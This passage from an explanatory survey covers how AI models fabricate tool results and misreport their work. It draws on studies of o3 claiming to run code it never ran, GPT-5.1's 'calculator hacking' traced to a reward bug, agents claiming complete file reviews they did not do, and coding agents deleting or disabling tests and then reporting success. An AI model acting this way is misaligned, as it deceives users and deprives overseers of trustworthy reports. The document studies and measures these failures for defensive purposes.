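They then used activation steering, adding the average difference between the two kinds of activation while the model generated text. At low strength, this reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and left its accuracy with correct returns at 100%. Its accuracy with false returns rose only from 23% to 29%, so the model replaced most of the additional false numbers it rejected with other wrong answers. In Gemma 4 31B, steering at the same strength lowered accuracy with false returns from 17% to 7%. At four times that strength, Qwen3-30B adopted just 3% of the false numbers, but its accuracy with correct returns fell to 10%.

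## Invented tool results: o3 and two controlled studies

In the experiments with corrupted returns, every false value came from a tool. A model can also supply the false value itself and present it as a tool's output. Such a fabricated tool result can arise in three situations:

- **No tool exists.** The model has no interpreter or search engine but writes that it used one.
- **The call never runs.** The model has a tool and writes a call, but the harness doesn't execute it, and the model answers as though it had.
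- **The tool returns nothing usable.** The return is empty, unreadable or cut off, and the model fills in the missing value.

The user may receive the same sentence in all three cases, such as "The account balance is $4,182.30, according to the bank's records," but the causes and remedies differ.

### Invented tools and invented arguments

Two related errors concern the call instead of the result. In the first, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gave ten models prompts designed to provoke this error, and some called tools named "wipe_disk" and "grant_admin", which they had not been given. When the models wrote their calls as plain text in JSON, a common format for structured data, they invented a tool 34 times in 600 attempts. When they used the provider's own tool interface, which restricts them to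 the declared tools, they did so three times. Part of the difference arose because several models declined to make any call far more often through the tool interface. With either method, a harness can catch every invented tool by checking the name against its own list before running the call.

In the second error, which is harder to catch, the model calls a real tool but makes up the value of an argument. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a case from the development of a factory-data system at Siemens. A user asked about quality problems at the bonding station, and the model, Qwen3-32B, queried the database for a station called "BOND-1". The station's identifier was S4, so the query returned no rows. The model reported that bonding quality was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

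To measure how common this is, Chethan put 72 ordinary questions to the same model, using simulated data from five manufacturing industries and a warehouse. The model made up 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%) when the identifier field accepted any text, and none when the field accepted only values from a list. The second version also gave the model background on each station, but Chethan expects that the list alone would remove most of the errors. That seems right, because without a list the model could only guess the identifier or ask for it. It is unclear how often a made-up identifier led to a false all-clear, because Chethan attributes 27 empty results to the 31 invented identifiers in the paper's text but counts the two groups separately in its table.

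Iyer's check would accept "BOND-1" if the field allows any text, since the tool exists and the value has the right type. Similar errors are common in programming agents too. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 recorded attempts to repair software. The share was 32.3% even among successful attempts, so agents often succeed despite a bad call.

In the bonding-station case, the tool really did return an empty result, and a reader of the trace can see the bad identifier in the call and the zero rows below it. When a model fabricates a result, the trace contains no tool output that supports it.

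### No tool at all: the pre-release o3

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which describes a test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no code interpreter. In one conversation, the model claimed to have used code to solve a problem in modular arithmetic, which works with remainders after division, and gave the answer 505690622. The correct answer is 408138267. The wrong number doesn't look suspicious, so a user who trusts the claim has no reason to repeat the calculation.

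The model also defended such claims when users questioned them. A user asked for a large random prime number, and the model gave a number divisible by 3. When the user objected, it blamed a copying mistake. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer.

Chowdhury and colleagues collected more than 1,000 conversations, some written by people and some by AI agents whose task was to draw out false claims, and used a language model to search them for patterns. The conversations were designed to provoke the behavior, so the count of 71 transcripts doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it. Unlike the unfinished model in this setup, the released o3 can browse the web and run Python during its chain of thought, according to OpenAI, so it would seldom need to pretend to use these tools. OpenAI's earlier reasoning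 models, o1 and o3-mini, made similar claims, and reasoning models made them more often than the company's GPT models.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest several causes, including the tendency of language models in general to state false things fluently and agree with the user. That doesn't explain why reasoning models would be worse, so the researchers also point to two features of how OpenAI builds these models.

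One is the outcome reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess that is right one time in twenty earns 0.05 on average, while an honest "I can't compute this" earns nothing, so training favors the guess. Pretending to run code may even help on some problems, because writing out an imaginary program and its output organizes the calculation. Loss masking doesn't prevent this, because the model writes the imaginary output itself.

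The other is that OpenAI's system discarded the model's chain of thought after each answer. If the user then asked how the model had obtained 505690622, the model could read its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it. It had to produce a plausible explanation, and for a nine-digit result "I ran it in Python" is more plausible than "I guessed". This can account for the elaborate excuses in later turns, but not for a false claim in the first answer, when the reasoning was still available.

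Transluce had no access to o3's training or hidden reasoning, so it could not test these explanations. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used open models to test the role of training. Each question, such as what time it is in Park Forest Village, could be answered only with a particular tool, but the model was given either no tool or an irrelevant one. Each setting had questions for 296 tools. The right response was to admit that the necessary tool was missing. A language model judged whether the tested model had instead invented a tool or used the irrelevant one.

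The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for versions of it trained with reinforcement learning to use tools. The last two rows show the version that reasons before each call, with remedies applied. The final column is the average reward on a separate set of tasks for which the right tools were available.

| Version | Failed with no tool (%) | Failed with an irrelevant tool (%) | Reward with the right tools |
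|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| The same, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| The same, with direct preference optimization | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Training on GSM8K's word problems, with no tools involved, also raised both failure rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning itself is the factor most closely associated with the increase. But the version that reasoned first also learned the training task much better, so it may just have acquired a stronger habit of calling tools. Models that can switch reasoning on and off allow a cleaner comparison, because the training is the same in both modes. With no tool available, Qwen3-8B failed on 4.1% of the questions without reasoning and 5.4% with it, a difference of about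 four questions. With an irrelevant tool, however, its failure rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, which a difference in training can't explain. For the larger Qwen3-32B, that rate rose only from 46.6% to 50.7%.

The measure also mixes two errors, inventing a tool and deceiving the user. In the no-tool setting, many questions named the missing tool and asked the model to use it. A model that calls that tool has invented a tool but hasn't necessarily deceived anyone yet. A real harness would return an error because the tool doesn't exist, and the model could still admit the problem. The high rates therefore show a strong tendency to act as if a tool were present, but they are less informative about what a user would finally read.

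Still, the experiment fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a model trained only on tool traces kept writing programs and made up their output after they switched off its interpreter. In this situation most of the fault lies in the model. An instruction in the prompt lowered the failure rate by less than three points. Preference training worked better, but it reduced the model's reward with the right tools by about a quarter. By contrast, the software around the model discards earlier reasoning, and a developer could change that without any training.

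### A call that the harness never ran

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested thirteen models on questions they answered with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The models ran in a ReAct harness, where a model marks its answer with the words "Final Answer:".

The harness had two weaknesses. It didn't stop the model after an action, so the model could go on to write an answer before the tool had run. It also checked the model's text for a final answer first, and if there was one, it ended the attempt and ignored any action in the same text. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Mumbai, and the model writes a correct call to the weather tool followed by "Final Answer: 31 °C". The harness passes the answer to the user and never calls the tool.

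The nine proprietary models made 469 attempts without a tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written an action and a final answer together. The usual ReAct safeguard of stopping generation at the word "Observation" would not reliably prevent this, because a model that goes directly from the action to the answer never writes that word.

The table gives figures for ten of the models. Under a fixed rule, an attempt counted as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the answer asserted a result or a completed action. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the attempts without a tool call, and the last column shows how many it considered fabricated.

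| Model | Attempts | Fabricated, by the rule (%) | Attempts without a call | Of these, fabricated according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 42.5 | 126 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 200 | 38.5 | 190 | 131 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200 | 18.0 | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 17.0 | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 200 | 14.5 | 120 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 200 | 11.0 | 30 | 28 |
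| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 10.5 | 28 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 200 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0.0 | 0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 0.0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule's rates are probably too low, since it missed about a third of the cases that the judge flagged. Neither measure has yet been compared with human labels. The harness also changed an argument of the first call in these runs, to study a separate question, but this couldn't affect attempts in which no call ran.

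Models that skipped the tool did not always make up a result. According to the judge, 272 of the 469 answers from proprietary models (58%) asserted a result. The others contained, for example, a placeholder or a statement of what the model intended to do. The models differed a lot. GPT-4.1 mini rarely skipped the tool, but when it did, it nearly always made up a result. GPT-4o mini skipped the tool in 120 attempts and made up a result in 29 of them.

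The interface can affect how often a model calls a tool. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of its attempts in this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, so Gurram treats the fabrication rates as properties of a model in this harness. The simulated tools don't appear to cause the fabrication. When four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with both kinds of tools, they fabricated results in 13.8% of attempts with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

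A common way of grading hid most of the problem. Like many synthetic tests, this one came with reference texts that described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the correct value. A simple text comparison accepted 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers because they mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram's program checked which calls had run and what they had returned, only 5.6% of the same answers were correct. People made similar mistakes when they graded against the references. The program and a majority of three annotators disagreed in 18 cases, and in eight of these the annotators had accepted a plausible answer from a model that had called no tool.

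A model that invents tool results can appear to show good judgment. Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never made a tool call where an error could be planted, yet an earlier analysis of these experiments appeared to show it rejecting 95% of the planted errors.

The harness is mostly at fault here, because it discarded a request without notifying the model or the user. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to building such software, proposes a rule that would prevent this: every call that has started must end as finished, failed or not run, with exactly one result. Gurram suggests using native function calling, stopping the model after each action, or refusing a final answer that follows an action the harness hasn't run. The model also contributed by writing the answer before it could have seen any result. GPT-4o could have done the same in each of 50 attempts but never did.

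### A tool that returns nothing usable

Even when the harness runs every call, the result may lack the value the user wants. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) tests what models do in that case. It uses 1,024 questions about 16 fictional internal systems, such as a bank's accounts or a hospital's test results. The answer to each is an exact value that only the tool can supply. The harness forces the model to call the tool at least once, and every call returns the same unusable result, so trying again doesn't help.

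The failures come in eight types. Two of them, a server error and a timeout, carry the status "error". The other six carry the status "ok" even though the value is missing or useless. For example, a request for an account balance may return "#Zx!!" or an empty record.

Sethi and colleagues count a response as dishonest if the model states a value without any warning or declines for a false reason, for example by claiming that it isn't allowed to see account balances when the tool exists for that purpose. A language model labeled the responses, and its labels agreed with a person's in 94.4% of a small sample. The main results cover the 688 questions that ask for something within the tool's stated purpose, because on the others a model can truthfully reply that the tool doesn't provide the information.

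The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly, with 86 questions per type of failure. The neutral prompt contains no instructions about tool output. The deployment prompt, written to resemble those in real products, tells the model to base its answer on the value the tool returns.

| What the tool returned | Status | Neutral prompt (%) | Deployment prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
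| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| Outdated or unavailable information | ok | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| A record without the necessary field | ok | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| An empty result | ok | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| A result cut off before the value | ok | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| A server error | error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| A timeout | error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| All types | | 10.2 | 14.1 |

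With the deployment prompt, the model reported every failure honestly when the status was "error". In Kraishan's experiments, too, models noticed explicit error messages far more often than plausible wrong values. Here, though, most of the unmarked failures are implausible, such as "#Zx!!" for a bank balance, and the model still gave an unqualified answer in almost a quarter of these cases.

Some of these answers aren't invented, because Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when a model repeats the tool's useless output as if it were the answer, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!". Few users would be fooled by that. Redacted and unreadable values, which are easy to repeat this way, account for about 61% of the dishonest responses with the deployment prompt. The study doesn't separate repeated values from invented ones, so the share of convincing false values may be well below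 14.1%.

The deployment prompt also raised the fabrication rate for three other models, by 17.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 for GPT-OSS-20B and 6.2 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Overall rates were higher for the smaller models. Prompts from popular agent frameworks, which are ready-made harnesses, had similar results. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly in 24.7% of cases with CrewAI's prompt, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 12.1% with smolagents'. None of the nine frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined had a prompt with instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

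They then tried to fix the problem by adding such an instruction. It required the model to begin its response with a line reading either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" whenever the tool hadn't returned a usable value. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. The share of dishonest responses fell from 14.1% (97 of the 688) to 0.9% (six).

Two other instructions told the model to check the tool's result but didn't name an alternative to answering. With these, 4.5% and 6.5% of responses were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues infer that the decisive factor is a named state that the model can report instead of a value. The original prompt requires an answer based on the returned value, so a model that finds no value has no approved way to comply, whereas the status line lets it report the failure. The line's position probably also helps, because the model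 has to write one word before it answers, and after "FAILED" it is much more likely to explain the failure than to give an account balance.

Part of the gain may also come from the instruction's list of failures to look for, which nearly matches the failures in the test. The list includes empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. Comparing this instruction with one that has the status line but no list would show how much each contributes. The instruction was less effective in other companies' prompts, where 3.6% to 6.1% of responses remained dishonest.

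Ordinary software can read the status line, so developers can use it as an alarm. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of the response was honest more than 99.6% of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated an answer in almost half of the cases, so a missing line is also a warning. The experiment can't show the rate of false alarms, because every tool return in it was unusable and a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score.

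The tool, the harness and the model share responsibility for this failure. The tool reported success without returning anything useful, the harness passed that report on, and the model answered despite receiving a useless result. Sethi and colleagues propose that the harness convert such results into explicit errors, which the model already handles well. This is easy for an empty record or a missing field, but harder for an outdated value, which the harness can recognize only if it has a limit on how old the information can be.

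### Where the remedies belong

Models seldom make up results when a tool has given them a good one. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions from professional fields such as finance and law, all of which required a tool. The tools returned usable values chosen to differ from what a model was likely to remember. The models added invented details in only 0.13% to 2.42% of cases. The test harness asked for the call and the answer in separate steps, so a model that made a valid call had the result before it wrote its answer. The tasks and models differ from those in the other studies, but the low rates suggest that models mostly fabricate results when they don't have real ones.

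Better harnesses can close many of these gaps without retraining the model, by running every call, reporting the ones that fail, and marking empty results as errors. But when a model claims in ordinary prose to have used a laptop, there is no tool call for the harness to intercept.

But they can compare the final answer with their own record of calls. Gurram's rule for counting fabrications makes this comparison, and when it flagged an answer, the language-model judge agreed 96% of the time. A harness with such a check could hold back an answer that cites a program's output when no program has run. The check would have to recognize every way of claiming to have used a tool. It also wouldn't help a user who sees only the answer, as is common in the deployed products covered in the next section.

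## False accounts of tool use in deployed products

Researchers provoked most of the invented results described so far. It is harder to establish how often models misreport their tool use in ordinary service, because users see the answers but not the traces, which the companies keep. The best-documented case is GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in November 2025. The model used the browser tool as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched the web, a new behavior that the company's researchers call calculator hacking.

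Suppose a user asks whether a 15% rise in a $2.40 bus fare is typical. The model uses the browser tool to work out that the new fare is $2.76, then writes about typical fare increases as though it had looked them up. The $2.76 is a real tool result, but the answer gives the false impression that the rest of it is based on a search.

### How a reward can teach a model to pretend to search

Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI traced the habit in December 2025 to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. For example, such a reward might give 1 for a correct answer and another 0.1 for any call to the web tool, whatever the call does.

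1. The model makes four attempts at a question that needs only a short calculation. All four are correct, and in two of them the model happens to do the sum with the browser tool.
2. Those two attempts earn 1.1 and the other two earn 1.0. With GRPO, the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. As with Lin and Xu's bonus for early code, training now works against some correct answers, in this case the two without a call.
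3. The model calls the tool more often. A real search would earn the same bonus, but it adds a lot of text and may bring back misleading pages. A sum is short and its result is nearly always right, so it is the cheapest way to collect the bonus.
4. After release there is no bonus to collect, but training has already changed the model's parameters, and the calls continue.

These steps explain the pointless call better than they explain the pretense. One likely reason for the pretense is that in training a web call usually comes just before text reporting what the search found, so the model is likely to produce such text after the call. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests another reason, that a calculation, unlike a real search, leaves the model with no sources to cite.

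### Measuring false claims in ChatGPT

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reported rates for this and 19 other kinds of misbehavior, based on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models. The researchers wanted to forecast a new model's behavior before its release. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then graded that reply once for each kind of misbehavior. After the release, it graded the new model's real replies in the same way, and the researchers compared these true rates with the forecasts.

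The table shows the categories closest to false accounts of work, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | What counts | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | Calculating with the browser tool while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | Misstating a tool's output or inventing a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
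| Misrepresenting work completion | Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming background work | Telling the user that work is continuing when it isn't | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Fabricated facts | Stating as true what the model's reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

About one GPT-5.4 reply in 480 contained a false statement about tools, compared with one in 1,540 for GPT-5.2. The rate of calculator hacking also tripled. At these sample sizes, its two rates correspond to very roughly 20 and 250 flagged replies, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate of false claims of finished work hardly changed, and the rate of false claims of background work fell by about half.

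The forecast mostly rules out the possibility that lying about tools rose because users asked GPT-5.4 for things that invite false claims. In the forecast, GPT-5.4 answered messages that people had sent to GPT-5.2, and it lied about tools in 198.2 of 100,000 replies. That is about three times GPT-5.2's rate in its own deployment, which was 65.0 of 100,000.

The cause of the rise in calculator hacking is less clear. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in these deployments. The rate fell to 11.0 in GPT-5.2, as we would expect from a corrected reward, but the training bug alone doesn't explain why it then rose again.

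### Why the forecast was 21 times too low

Based on the forecast of 1.7, calculator hacking should have almost disappeared. To find the source of such forecasting errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own deployment. If that simulation also gives the wrong rate, the error must come from the simulated environment rather than the users' messages. The environment was the main cause of most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

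They suspect the main problem was that the software used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. Tools are a further difficulty, because a web search in a simulation may not return what it would have returned to the user. Calculator hacking is probably more sensitive to such differences than most misbehavior, since it starts with a call to one particular tool. If the simulated model has less reason or opportunity to make that call, the behavior is less likely to begin. The forecast for lying about tools, which a model can do in text alone, was off by only 4%.

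The researchers filed the forecast in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates but six weeks after GPT-5.4 came out, so it could not have affected the release. An earlier version of the method did play a part. In the March system card, OpenAI reports a similar simulation and takes its results as a sign that very significant increases in misaligned behavior were unlikely. Two of the tool-related rates then tripled, although both remained well below 1%.

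### What the graders and the filters leave uncertain

Even a good grader can give a misleading rate when a behavior is this rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies contain a lie about a tool. A grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest replies will flag 90 lies and about 100 honest replies, so the measured rate will be almost double the true one. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues still describe the rates as the output of a fixed procedure that may be imperfect. A constant error of this kind matters less for comparing two models than for estimating how often users encounter a lie.

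Graders can also miss cases. To label a claim as a fabricated fact, for example, they need to see doubt about it in the model's chain of thought, so a model that stopped writing down its doubts would appear to improve. Claims about tool use are easier to check, at least when the conversation record includes the calls.

The sample is also limited to ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" models, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the API or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Excluding attachments may matter a good deal, since a model given a long document can falsely claim to have read all of it.

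OpenAI has also tested its simulation on coding agents, using about 120,000 records of its own employees' work with Codex. It reported that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories of that test. Companies now routinely track false reports by such agents. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims" and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviors in coding traffic.

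### Files that coding agents say they have read

A coding agent may read hundreds of files and run for an hour before it reports, and few users read the log. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to compare the final report with the log. In each of its five tasks, an agent must review a set of files to plan a software team's next work period, vet mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security, check a server configuration, or decide whether a payment service is ready for release. The files all fit into each model's context window, so an agent has no technical reason to skip any.

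They tested 12 models, 20 times on each task. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the four open models ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

A program counted a file as touched if at least one line found nowhere else in the set had entered the context of the agent or a subagent. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the list of untouched files with the final report. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. The table shows what agents reported in those runs.

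| Model | Runs that skipped a file (%) | Of these, claimed a complete review (%) | Didn't mention the gap (%) | Admitted the gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0 | 73.6 | 1.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.0 | 73.7 | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0 | 57.6 | 37.3 | 5.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60.0 | 51.7 | 13.3 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82.0 | 9.8 | 65.9 | 24.4 |
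| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 55.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| All 12 models | 67.9 | 52.8 | 27.5 | 19.6 |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the user, which is 55% of all runs. Opus 5 either admitted the gap or falsely claimed to have read everything, while Grok 4.6 usually didn't mention it. Leaving out the gap is less serious than making a false claim, but the prompt had asked each agent to report how it scoped its review, so the agents that did this omitted information the user had requested.

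The count is lenient toward the agents. In 17.8% of the runs that accessed every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, yet it passed even if it claimed to have read the files in full.

Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each task, so agents that skipped files could miss some. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, at 76.8%. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the lines needed to see it and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Evidently the false claim doesn't cause the misses, and admitting a gap doesn't make the review better, but a user who learns of the gap knows to look again.

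Delegation didn't solve the problem. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to touch every file, but when they still missed some, between 83% and 100% of their reports were misleading, depending on the model. The main agent can also mislead without noticing, because it may see only a subagent's summary. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

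Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations. A grader that sees only the final report may prefer one that claims a complete review to one that admits a gap, which would train the model to hide gaps. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always did the work they reported. In that case, the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming it, and the difference appeared only when the work became tedious. The experiments don't test either explanation. After o3's false claims, OpenAI tried to address the first problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. But a model may learn to admit that it can't do an impossible task without learning to admit that it stopped a long one early.

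The rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files with scattered evidence partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

### Reports from real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examines 8,600 recorded sessions of ordinary programming work. Selena Zhang conducted the study for Transluce, the lab that had examined o3. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of such agents. Claude Opus 5 checked each record for overselling, which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the record supports. GPT-5.6-sol then made the best case against each finding that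 Opus 5 had marked as severe and could overturn it.

A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going into live use. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. In 1.9% of sessions, which may include some of the same ones, agents seriously weakened the checks on their work without permission, for example by disabling tests.

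In one session, an agent was supposed to convert a set of tests to a new format. According to its reasoning, it couldn't get one of them to pass and deleted it. Its report to the user then listed "Integration Tests Converted" with a check mark.

In another case, an agent was supposed to ask the user a series of questions about a planned product and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls to it came back empty. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved the list as the user's decisions. The user found out only because the summary described answers to questions that had never appeared on the screen. Sethi and colleagues provoked the same failure by having tools return useless results, but here the invented answers would have guided other agents' work.

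In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Dongmei Zhang (2026) used SWE-chat to study what happens after a false report is discovered, looking at cases in which the agent admitted its report was wrong. Overstated success was the most common kind, ahead of misreported observations, evidence credited to the wrong source and faulty technical explanations. On average, dealing with a false report took another 4.3 user messages and 12.7 minutes. These figures cover only false reports that someone noticed. A false report that nobody questions takes up no time at first but may do more damage later.

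### Why the rates cannot be compared

It would be easy to line up 0.2% for lies about tools in ChatGPT, 1.8% for severe overselling in coding sessions and 80.4% for misleading reviews, and conclude that coding agents are far less honest than chat assistants. The three figures are shares of different things. OpenAI counts single replies, and Transluce counts whole sessions. If each reply has a 0.2068% chance of containing a lie about a tool, independently of the others, then a conversation with 20 replies contains at least one such lie with probability

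1 − (1 − 0.002068)²⁰ ≈ 0.041.

The rate by conversation is 4.1%, more than twice Transluce's figure. OpenAI's count also includes replies that had nothing to do with tools, which lowers its rate. If every lie about a tool came from the one reply in ten where a tool was relevant, the rate among those replies would be 2.1%. OverclaimBench's 80.4% is biased upward because it leaves out every run in which the agent had nothing to conceal.

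The definitions differ as much as the units. Transluce's 1.8% covers only severe cases, while OpenAI counts any false statement about a tool, even a trivial one. In OverclaimBench, a report can also count as misleading because of what it omits. Transluce's study still counts a false claim that the agent corrects three messages later, whereas OpenAI's graders judge one reply at a time. Smyth and colleagues quote another figure from Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 coding sessions, where inaccurate self-reporting makes up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. That figure doesn't show how many sessions contained misalignment.

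Comparisons within one study are safer if the method stays the same, as it did for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but they can still mislead. The models in Transluce's study worked on different sessions that were not randomly assigned, so a model that developers trusted with harder tasks would have had more chances to oversell what it did.

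## Needless tool use: measurements and remedies

GPT-5.1's calculations with the browser tool misled users, and most of those calculations probably didn't need the tool, since a model that strong can add 15% to a bus fare without one. A needless call takes time, costs money, adds text to the context window and may return a wrong result. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) use the term "tool overuse" for calling a tool on a task the model could have completed correctly without one.

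Their measure multiplies two shares. The first, α, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without tools. The second, β, is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway when it has the choice. The overuse rate is

O = α · β.

A model's overuse rate is the share of all questions on which it calls a tool even though it can answer without one. On GSM8K's word problems, the rate was 66.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.3% for Mistral 7B. Llama could solve about 82% of the problems without tools, so it called a tool on roughly four in five of those. Qian and colleagues also gave 50 GSM8K problems to two agent systems built on GPT models. The agents took about ten times as long as GPT alone. One, XAgent, used its file system 35 times, in some cases to save results it had already saved.

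### When a call is worth making

A trace doesn't show whether a tool call was necessary, because that depends on what the model would have answered without it. Researchers have to run the model again without tools, and because its answers may vary between attempts, they also have to decide how often it must be right. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) treat a tool as unnecessary only if the model answers correctly in all ten attempts. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) treat a question as simple if the model is right in at least four of eight.

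Under these thresholds, the same tool call can be classified in opposite ways. A model that gets a question right 70% of the time has a 3% chance of ten correct answers in a row and a 94% chance of at least four in eight. A tool call on that question would therefore almost always count as necessary in the first study and as needless in the second.

Zeng and colleagues also give a rule that avoids the threshold. The model should call a tool if

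P(correct with the tool) − P(correct without it) > extra cost of the call / value of a correct answer.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 and a tool call costs 2 cents. The call is then worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.02. For 20 + 20, the model is almost always right with or without a calculator, so the gain is close to 0 and the model should answer directly. For 39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703 − 702,386,298, it might be right 1% of the time alone and 98% with the calculator, a gain of 0.97, so it should make the call. This decision is difficult because the model must estimate these probabilities before it has tried either option.

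### Calls on easy and hard tasks

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (May 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues tested the decision whether to call a tool, using tasks of controlled difficulty. The tasks require calculation, factual knowledge or following a procedure step by step. They come from 15 environments, each with its own tools, and include 750 test tasks at each of three difficulty levels. Easy tasks include naming the capital of France and predicting the output of `print(2+3)`. Hard ones include arithmetic with trillions, questions about invented organizations that appear only in the tool's documents, and tracing a program through 20 rounds of a loop.

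On the 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482, almost two per task. Sun and colleagues conclude that models overuse tools by default. The Llama figure supports this, because Llama solves about 75% of the easy tasks without tools. Qwen3-1.7B solves only 37% of them without tools, so it needed many of its calls.

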